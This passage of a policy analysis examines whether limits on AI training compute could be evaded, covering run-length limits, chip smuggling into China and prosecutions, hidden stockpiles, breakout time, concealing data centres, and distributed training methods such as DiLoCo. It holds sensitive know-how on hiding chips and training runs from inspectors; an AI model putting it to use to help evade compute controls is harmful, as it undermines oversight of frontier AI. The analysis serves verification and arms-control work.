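| Current rates | 1.35× | 3× | 3.5× | 2.65 | 4.5 months |
| Illustrative restriction | 1.2× | 1.35× | none | 0.48 | 25 months |

The limit is longer for a developer who can add newly bought chips during the run, because they then have no reason to wait for a bigger budget. Epoch AI considers this realistic and puts the limit at 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and at that rate would reach the limit around 2027.

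Real developers do not seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the model on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest version of the limit (then 5.4 months) but none of the others. The average run used a type of chip that was already two and a half years old, and researchers told the author they gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware. The author rejected the model as a description of how developers decide, but found most of its limits plausible. In reply, a researcher at Epoch AI defended a limit of about a year, at least while hardware and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have.

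### Slow runs under a halt

That condition matters because a strict agreement would slow the progress that makes long runs wasteful. Evaders could no longer easily upgrade their chips, and might be unable to raise more money without attracting attention. Algorithms would also improve more slowly. The MIRI draft restricts research on them directly, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods.

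In the last row of the table, spending stops growing, hardware improves by 20% a year and algorithms improve by 35%. These rates are only illustrative, but under them the longest worthwhile run increases from 4.5 months to about two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 2,100 H100s over 4.5 months, but fewer than 400 over 25 months. So the more successfully an agreement stops progress, the more attractive a slow run on a small cluster becomes. An evader would also be less likely to finish behind a competitor, since law-abiding companies would have stopped releasing better models.

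If all progress stopped, the formula would set no limit, but practical obstacles would remain. Chips and cables break. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook for Meta's OPT model, which records that engineers could not keep 128 machines training for more than a day or two without a failure. A small cluster has fewer parts that can fail on a given day, but its owner must find spare parts and keep skilled staff for the whole run.

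A very small cluster may also have too little memory. At 16-bit precision, DeepSeek-V3's parameters alone take up about 1.3 terabytes, slightly more than sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s can hold, and training needs several times that much. An owner could keep some of the data in slower memory, which would slow training further, or train a smaller model.

A long run also gives the authorities more time to find it. If they have a 5% chance of discovering a hidden cluster in any month, a three-month run would escape discovery 86% of the time and a two-year run 29% of the time. A smaller cluster would probably be harder to find, because it uses less electricity and fewer people know about it, so the evader has to weigh a longer run against a lower monthly risk.

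### Experiments before the final run

A developer needs more compute to produce a model than the final run uses, because most of the work comes earlier. Developers test methods at small scale, generate training data and train models they never release. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying that a company wants to be sure its algorithm is right before it commits to a large run.

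Denain and Wu provide the best available estimate of this overhead. They compared three companies' total spending on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of their final training runs. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The last two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Each company's total was therefore about four to ten times the cost of its final runs.

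Denain and Wu caution that their figures measure spending, and that experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. The ratio in FLOP would therefore be lower. But companies pay for chips by the hour, whether or not the chips are busy, so spending is a reasonable guide to how long an evader would need a cluster.

DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours do not include its earlier experiments. If the final run used the same share of the project's total chip-hours as at these three companies, the whole project would have taken 12 to 29 million chip-hours. On 2,048 chips, that would take 8 to 19 months, compared with 57 days for the final run alone.

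An evader could avoid some of this work by copying methods that others have already tested. Both Chinese companies were behind the frontier and could learn from its leaders, yet their figures suggest that copying helps less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* draws the same conclusion from their spending. But these companies were competing to improve their models. An evader who only wants to reproduce a model with a published design has less to find out, and could perhaps manage with a much smaller overhead. Experiments also don't need one large cluster, because a developer can run many of them separately on a few chips each.

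### Which thresholds need tens of thousands of chips

The next table applies the formula to the thresholds in current laws and proposals. It counts H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation and covers only the final run.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure appears | 90 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: approval | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: post-training ban | 33 | 8 | 4 |
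| 10^24 | MIRI draft: training ban | 325 | 80 | 40 |
| 10^25 | EU law; Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban | 3,300 | 800 | 400 |
| 10^26 | California and New York laws | 33,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Largest known run (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's ban; Miotti and colleagues' ban | 330,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Premise 2 holds for a ban at 10^27 FLOP. Even a two-year run would need 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the experiments would add to that.

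The number of chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish and whether it must also run experiments. A company that wants to finish in 90 days needs about 33,000 H100s. An evader willing to take a year needs only 8,000, but would need between 35,000 and 83,000 if it also had to do the usual experiments. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the number of organisations able to train one will probably grow as well.

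A 10^25 FLOP training run does not need a very large cluster. About 800 H100s can complete it in a year, and even with ten times as much chip time for experiments, the total stays below 10,000 H100s.

It fails by a much wider margin at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 80 H100s would reach in a year. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because some nearly leading models of 2025 were only slightly above it. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. By the same formula, 400 H100s could match gpt-oss-120B's total in a year.

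The draft's limit on unmonitored clusters is better suited to such small runs. It allows at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and these would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. However, they would pass the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in six months and the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days.

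## How small leaks and hidden stocks accumulate

Premise 4 is that small leaks never add up to enough chips for a forbidden run, and premise 5 is that someone would notice if they did. Hidden chips can come from a flow, as smugglers move new chips past a control year after year, or from a stock that an owner acquired before the control existed and never declared. The evidence on flows is better because several researchers have tried to estimate how many chips got past US export controls into China.

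### Estimates of the flow into China

In the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. This is the median of a probabilistic model, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median is about eleven times the 12,500 chips that they had given even odds of a concerted effort exceeding that year, in a forecast from October 2023.

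They relied on reports by six news outlets and on their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among sellers who stated how much stock they had, server listings offered about 1,200 chips each and listings for separate cards about 400, which implied about 100,000 H100s in total in December 2024. The authors call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and two sellers may advertise the same goods.

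Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 and approaches the total from two directions. One estimate starts with chips that left the legitimate supply chain:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Nobody knows what share of smuggling has come to light. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and allows for anything from 10% up to 60% or 80% (it gives both upper figures). Its median estimate of total smuggling is 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 arrived. If only 10% of smuggling had come to light, the same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million, and if 80% had, about 160,000.

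The other estimate starts with the market inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through such sellers

Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers operated in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through them. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each uncertain quantity and record the spread of the results. A weighted blend of the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

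Epoch AI compares its figures with those of Grunewald and Fist and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
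| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among the three estimates is less reassuring because an error by CNAS would affect all of them. Zakaria built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their combined speed tripled. Smugglers had switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. An authority that counted only chips would have missed most of the growth in computing power.

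For China, premise 4 is almost certainly false. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval for 2024 is more than twice Grunewald and Aird's benchmark of 25,000 chips a year, and far above the "tens or hundreds" that CNAS proposed as a goal in 2023. But China is unusually favourable to smugglers because, as Epoch AI notes, selling restricted chips is legal there. If China joined an international agreement and enforced it, resellers could no longer advertise online, and there would probably be much less smuggling.

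### What prosecutors have proved

Two cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, so the estimates depend heavily on how those cases turn out.

| Case | H100-equivalents, per Epoch AI | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 141,000 | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; one missing |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Under investigation; no charges announced |
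| Aperia | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty plea by the owner |
| Eight smaller cases | about 18,000 | Various |

The largest case involves servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor (press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that the three sold servers worth about $2.5 billion to a company in Southeast Asia and had them sent on to China.

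Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will begin in March 2027 instead of November 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

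Sun's plea is strong evidence that diversion took place, but the $2.5 billion is still the prosecutors' figure. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025. To allow for this, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth arrived.

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, is much weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers with only about 86,000. Epoch AI's case rests on the missing 50,000, and its model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister sees no evidence that the hardware left his country, where Megaspeed has its data centres. On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said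 it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory. It denies wrongdoing, and Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US government has announced no charges against it.

Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. That is still far more than premise 4 allows.

The clearest proven quantity of smuggled chips is small. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Texas shell company called Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney calling this the first conviction for diverting AI chips. The authorities stopped some of the shipments, and by Epoch AI's reading of the plea deal, 1,776 chips reached China. A single developer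 with all of those chips could have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about five and a half months at 40% utilisation.

A case in Singapore shows how modest purchases can add up to a large total. Prosecutors say that two companies bought 917 servers from the supplier Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. That is an average of about 22 servers per transaction, or 180 chips if each server had the usual eight. A regulator might well have dismissed any one of these purchases as small. Together they come to about 7,300 chips, which could perform more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year if they were H100s. The charges concern the companies' dealings with Aperia, not where the servers ended up.

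### A steady leak into one cluster

Suppose that f chips reach the same hidden cluster every year and that each starts work as soon as it arrives. After T years the cluster has f × T chips. Since the number grew steadily from zero, they have worked for f × T² / 2 chip-years in total. The time needed to perform C FLOP is therefore

T = √(2C / (f × s × u))

where s is the speed per chip (in FLOP per year) and u is utilisation. Because the chips both accumulate and keep working, the total grows with the square of the time. A leak one-hundredth the size takes only ten times as long.

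| Leak into one cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 H100s a year | 21 months | 5.7 years | 18 years | 57 years |
| 500 H100s a year | 7 months | 21 months | 5.7 years | 18 years |
| 5,000 H100s a year | 2 months | 7 months | 21 months | 5.7 years |

A leak of 500 chips a year is within CNAS's figure of "hundreds". It would be enough to break the MIRI draft's ban on training in seven months and pass the EU's threshold in under two years, but it would not threaten a ban at 10^27 FLOP. The table overstates what an evader could do, because it leaves out the compute used for experiments and because few developers would keep one run going for more than a year or two while better methods appear.

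It also assumes that no chips fail. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, a leak of 500 chips a year would leave about 2,000 working after five years instead of 2,500. The cluster could never grow beyond 5,000 chips, or ten years' worth of smuggling, because at that size failures would match arrivals.

### Many buyers or one

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China is comparable to everything xAI had at the end of 2025. But xAI could decide how to use all of its chips, while the smuggled chips have many owners and so can't be treated as a single cluster. If each owner had 300 H100-equivalents, there would be 2,200 separate clusters, and none could reach even 10^25 FLOP in a year.

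Reported orders suggest that much of the trade is on this scale. The Wall Street Journal found that many sellers handled dozens of chips a month, according to Epoch AI's review of the press coverage, and one seller told the New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 at a time. Scattered ownership protects only rules with a high limit. A buyer of 300 chips is harmless under a ban at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but under the MIRI draft, 300 H100s would reach the forbidden 10^24 in a little over three months.

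Some orders are much larger. A broker who calls himself William arranged the sale of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. That company may have had enough hardware to repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in about six weeks, although nothing suggests that it planned to.

A developer with enough money could also collect 8,000 chips by buying from dozens of small suppliers. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones did in the United States, with delivery in weeks instead of months. Chips that companies are already using are harder to collect, though a government could requisition them.

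If the reports about the Supermicro servers are right, one buyer may already have a share of the chips large enough for frontier training. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that a company in Thailand received the servers and that they then went to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies and a leading AI developer. Alibaba denies receiving them. All 141,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^27 FLOP in about seven months, and half of them would take about 14 months. In practice, Alibaba would need many of its chips to serve customers, as OpenAI does.

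A developer can also use a large cluster without importing it. According to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, the US government let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad for years and only recently moved to restrict this. Alibaba was a Megaspeed customer. Its Singaporean subsidiary Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips because they never enter China. But for a rule about who may train which model, 50,000 chips matter as much in Malaysia as in Shanghai if the same developer controls them.

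### How soon the authorities notice

Repeated smuggling is risky, which supports premise 5. If the authorities intercepted 2% of consignments, a smuggler who sent 200 consignments of 50 chips would have less than a 2% chance of getting them all through. Catching a smuggler once can also expose earlier shipments through invoices and bank records, which is why Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illegal trades.

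But discovering a shipment doesn't recover its chips. At an interception rate of 2%, the authorities would seize about four of the 200 consignments, and 9,800 chips would arrive. If the first seizure ended the whole operation, the smuggler would still deliver 49 consignments on average, or 2,450 chips. The number of chips that arrive depends more on how the authorities respond to a discovery than on how likely any one discovery is.

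The known cases suggest a slow response. The indictment dates the start of the Supermicro scheme to around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges. Officials had become suspicious earlier and stopped shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer. But according to The Indian Express' account of the indictment, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, when a Commerce Department officer came in December 2025 to inspect servers the buyer supposedly had in storage, Sun helped stage dummies in place of the real ones, which had already gone to China.

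The indictment explicitly places $510 million worth of servers in China, equivalent to about 29,000 H100s at the average price in the case. A single developer with all of them could have passed 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days, well before the end of 2025.

Officials noticed a possible problem with Megaspeed early. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. But Commerce did not add Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. The listing bars them from buying American technology without a licence.

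Grunewald and Aird had similarly forecast that suspicion would probably arise early but might at first lead only to more investigation. Diplomacy can cause further delay. CNA reports that the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

Once chips are inside China, American officials can do little to find them. BIS has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist, and Chinese law limits what the officers can investigate in China. Independent researchers have traced Western chips in Russian weapons, but only because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the hardware. Nobody in China has a similar opportunity or motive. An agreement that allowed inspections in China would remove part of this difficulty.

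### Stocks bought before a restriction

Smuggling takes time, and every shipment risks detection. A government or company that sees a restriction coming can avoid both problems by buying chips while they are still legal. It may do this without firmly intending to cheat. A government may fear that its rivals will cheat and want some chips in reserve, and a company may expect chips to become scarce and expensive.

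Export controls have already given buyers an incentive to stockpile chips. DeepSeek stockpiled its H800s before the 2023 ban, more than a year before it trained V3. Nvidia began selling the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, in 2024. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth by the time Washington restricted it in April 2025, which Epoch AI equates to about 220,000 H100s. Ordinary demand may account for most of those purchases, but the chips remained in China after the restriction.

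An international agreement would probably give even more warning. Governments would negotiate for months or years, and treaties usually take effect some time after signing. Even the American diffusion rule, which needed no negotiation with other countries, allowed four months between publication and the planned start of its restrictions.

Existing chips are harder to trace than new ones. A regulator can compare the output of a few factories with the sales of a few manufacturers, so a missing batch of new chips shows up as a discrepancy. Older chips may have passed through several resellers and owners, and some have broken or been scrapped. Manufacturers have had little reason to track them. Grunewald and Fist point out that under American law an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation, which encourages companies to do only minimal checks.

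After about two years of investigation by several governments, there is still no public explanation of where 50,000 chips linked to Megaspeed are. They could be in China, in a warehouse, or in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit. A treaty inspector would face similar gaps in the records of thousands of owners, most of them innocent. When smuggled A100s first appeared on the Chinese market in 2023, Grunewald and Fist could not rule out that the sellers had bought them legally before the export controls began.

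### One per cent of a very large number

A small error in a worldwide register would leave many chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. A register that missed 1% of that would omit 220,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in under five months. China's share is about 2 million, so a Chinese declaration that was 99% complete would omit 20,000.

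The next table shows how many hidden chips it would take to reach each limit in a year, their share of the world's stock, and the estimated electricity they would need. The electricity estimate assumes 1.25 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling. This figure is rough, but it matches US officials' estimate of 100 megawatts for the diverted servers if those servers held the 80,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro case.

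| Limit (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for a one-year run | Share of the world's stock | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 0.0004% | 100 kilowatts |
| 10^25 | 800 | 0.004% | 1 megawatt |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 0.04% | 10 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | 0.4% | 100 megawatts |

No register of 22 million chips is likely to be accurate to 0.004%, so a register alone cannot rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. Even a ban at 10^27 FLOP would require the register to be more than 99.6% complete if a single evader might hold all the missing chips. Usually the missing chips would be spread among many owners, as smuggled chips are. The main exception is a government that decides to cheat, because it can tell all its agencies and companies to hold back chips and then collect them in one place.

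### Keeping a secret data centre running

Chips in a warehouse are easy to hide. Ten thousand of them fit into 1,250 ordinary servers, which need no electricity until someone turns them on. Training is harder to conceal because each H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that the owner must remove.

Larger sites are easier for an inspector to detect. A 100-megawatt site uses as much electricity as 80,000 homes. It normally needs its own substation, high-voltage lines and rows of cooling equipment, all of which satellites can see. A one-megawatt site could fit inside an ordinary factory or office building. The hardware for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP would draw ten megawatts, and how easily an inspector could detect it depends largely on who is hiding it. A private company would have to explain the load to its electricity supplier,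 while a government could use a military base or an industrial plant that already consumes far more.

People and network connections can also reveal a site. Builders, engineers and guards all learn something about it, and any of them may talk. Even a few machines can attract attention if they are online, as the 32 chips in China Telecom's network did, but a training cluster can stay offline once it has its data.

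Dividing the chips among several sites makes each site less conspicuous but gives the authorities more sites to find. If a hidden site has a 1% chance of discovery each month, it has an 89% chance of escaping discovery for a year, but ten such sites have only a 30% chance of all escaping. Splitting up helps evasion only if it makes each site much harder to find. Splitting up a 100-megawatt complex may do that, but splitting up a single rack probably would not.

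A hidden stock also deteriorates. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59% of the original stock would still work after five years of use. The owner could repair some servers with parts from others, but could not openly ask the manufacturer for help. Chips in storage would wear out more slowly.

Chips also lose value as newer ones appear. An A100 from 2020 uses more electricity than an H100 for the same work. An old stock soon counts for little in a race with competitors who can buy new chips, but it keeps its full value under a fixed limit on training, because 10^25 FLOP is the same amount of computation on any chip. The chips that trained GPT-4, for example, could still repeat that run.

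### Breakout time

Arms control specialists use the term breakout time for how long a state would need to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon once it decided to break its commitments. For a limit on AI training, the equivalent is the time from the decision to cheat until the forbidden model is complete:

breakout time = time to obtain chips + time to install them + C / (N × s × u)

An agreement can stop a violation only if detection and response together take less time than the violator needs to acquire chips, install them and complete the training run. A hidden stock removes the time needed to acquire chips. If the owner also keeps those chips installed and uses them for work that looks permitted, only the training run is left in which to detect and stop the violation.

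| Hidden stock | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100-equivalents | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years |
| 20,000 (1% of China's total) | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 220,000 (1% of the world's total) | 1 day | 13 days | 4.4 months |

A stock also makes a continuing leak more dangerous. An evader who starts with nothing and smuggles in 5,000 H100s a year needs 21 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. If the same evader starts with 5,000 chips, one year's worth of smuggling, the run takes less than 13 months, a saving of almost nine months.

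These times leave out experiments, which could multiply the work several times. But an evader could do many of the experiments beforehand, in secret or as permitted research. Breakout time would then shrink towards the figures in the table.

The United States took at least 22 months from the start of its investigation into Megaspeed to blacklist the company, which would be far too slow to stop a five-month breakout. A treaty could set deadlines for inspections and sanctions, and governments would presumably act faster if they suspected a forbidden training run rather than an illegal sale. But they would still need to be confident enough in the evidence to act, and a gap in a register is weak evidence.

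Hidden chips matter less if a state is willing to cheat openly. It could expel the inspectors and use its declared chips, which in China's case would be about 2 million H100-equivalents. If chips in many data centres could all work on the same model, at 40% utilisation they would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 15 days. Another 20,000 from a secret stock would save a few hours. A secret stock becomes important when the agreement has disabled the declared chips or moved them out of the state's control.

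## Distributed training: whether the chips must be in one place

Premise 3 is that the chips for a frontier run must sit together on one fast network. If so, a few thousand chips in many separate rooms are only small clusters, and an authority can concentrate on large buildings. The premise was close to true until recently, but since 2023 researchers have developed ways to train one model at several distant sites over much slower connections. An evader who used these methods would lose some efficiency, and nobody has yet trained a model near the frontier over ordinary internet connections.

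### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually spread training over many chips using data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. At every step, each group computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy. This keeps the copies identical, but no group can start the next step until it has the average.

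A gradient has one number for every parameter, so exchanging it takes a long time on a slow connection. Epoch AI gives the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per number, sending one gradient and receiving the average would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training takes about 235,000 steps, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

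Data centres solve the problem with much faster cables. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of ordinary training of a model of this size at several linked sites. For the chips to spend even half their time computing, the links would have to carry about 320 gigabits per second, over 5,000 times as much as the home connection. Distance also adds delay. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, cited in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, points out that every connection along a route takes time to load and unload data, and that signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light.

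Large models also don't fit on one chip, so developers divide the model among several. Chips that share a layer have to exchange results several times within each step, which requires even faster links. The methods below mostly keep these chips together and separate groups of chips that can each hold a whole copy of the model. A limit on the memory of unregistered clusters can therefore make scattered training harder.

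### Low-communication training

In low-communication training, separate groups of chips work alone for many steps and exchange results rarely. The best-known method comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle of four stages:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, whose parameters are θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and H was usually 500.
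3. Each site m subtracts its new parameters θ_m from the old ones. The M sites then average these differences: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m).
4. An outer update uses Δ to change θ, and every site receives the new model and begins again.

If the outer update simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new model would be the average of the sites' models. The researchers got better results with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

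With 500 inner steps, the sites communicate one five-hundredth as often as in ordinary training. In the main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same compute and data. However, the largest model in the study had only 400 million parameters.

When each site did a fixed amount of training, going from eight sites to 64 took eight times as much compute but improved perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95. This result would matter more than the main one to an evader with many small sites.

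### Compressed and overlapping exchanges

DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent, but each one still involves the whole model, and the chips stand idle until it finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. The sites exchange one fragment of the model at a time on a staggered schedule, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once. They continue training while a fragment is in transit, and blend the averaged version into their own when it arrives. The sites also shorten each number from 32 bits to 4 before sending it, which cuts the data to an eighth. Tests showed no loss of quality from this, even in models with a billion parameters.

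In simulations, distributed training could keep chips computing 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300. Larger models did not necessarily need faster links, because each step takes longer to compute, which leaves more time to exchange data.

In Epoch AI's example, exchanging results between sites only once every 500 steps would cut communication time from 5,000 years to about 11. Also using 4-bit numbers would cut it to about 16 months, and much of that could overlap with computation, so bandwidth alone would no longer rule out the run. However, nobody has shown that DiLoCo works with such rare exchanges on a model of this size, and no home computer could hold the model.

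### How much compute is lost

When sites train separately, their models diverge, and averaging the models wastes part of the work. Charles and colleagues measured this waste by training models of different sizes with ordinary methods and with DiLoCo. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the loss, so a positive number means a worse model.

| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
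| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty for splitting training across sites rises with the number of sites and falls as models grow. With two sites, DiLoCo beat ordinary training for the largest models tested.

Loss falls so slowly with compute that making up even these small percentages takes a lot of extra training. Epoch AI calculates from this study that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites raises the compute needed by another factor of 1.5, then M sites need about M^0.195 times as much compute as one. For 10,000 sites, this is a factor of 6. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, since the study included no runs with more than eight sites.

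A different calculation shows how uncertain the larger figure is. Charles and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of sites. To keep L constant as M grows, N has to grow by a factor of M^0.118. They gave each model 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N, and the extra compute is a factor of about M^0.24. That gives 1.6 for eight sites, close to Epoch AI's figure, but almost 9 for 10,000. Both results could also be too high for a frontier model, because neither allows for the way the penalty shrinks in larger models.

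The loss adds one factor, η, to the inequality for training compute:

hidden chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time × η ≥ compute that the capability requires

The training efficiency η is 1 for a single site, and Epoch AI estimates it at about 0.67 for eight sites and 0.17 for 10,000. A model that one site could train in a year with 8,000 H100s would therefore need about 12,000 across eight sites, or about 48,000 across 10,000 sites, to train in the same time.

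The computation wasted by training across several sites affects the model's quality but not its legal status, because a training threshold counts every operation the chips perform. A developer who performs 10^26 FLOP at eight sites has reached California's threshold, even though the model may be no better than one trained with 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site.

Slow exchanges can also leave chips idle. The volunteers who trained INTELLECT-1, one of the largest decentralised models, ran their machines independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising them. The chips were therefore waiting about 16% of the time, a modest delay compared with 5,000 years.

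### Training without waiting for every site

With the original DiLoCo, all the sites still have to wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each site trains at its own pace and sends its results to a central synchroniser. Once enough sites have sent results, the synchroniser allows a short grace period for the others, then updates a fragment of the model, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. The other sites keep training if one breaks down.

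The researchers trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on eight groups of chips and matched the results of ordinary training. They also mixed two types of Google's TPU chips, with the slowest group running 18% behind the fastest, and then varied the speeds by a further 10%. The model trained with the grace period was about as good as when every group waited for the others, but it was clearly worse without the grace period.

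The result with mixed chips is relevant to evasion because someone who collects chips from many small shipments will probably end up with several types. But Google used only two types of its own chips, with its own software and engineers.

The method can raise utilisation in very large clusters, where some chip is always failing. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, training split across eight separate groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue without the failed chips. The real training runs used only thousands of chips, and a small evader would have far fewer failures to work around.

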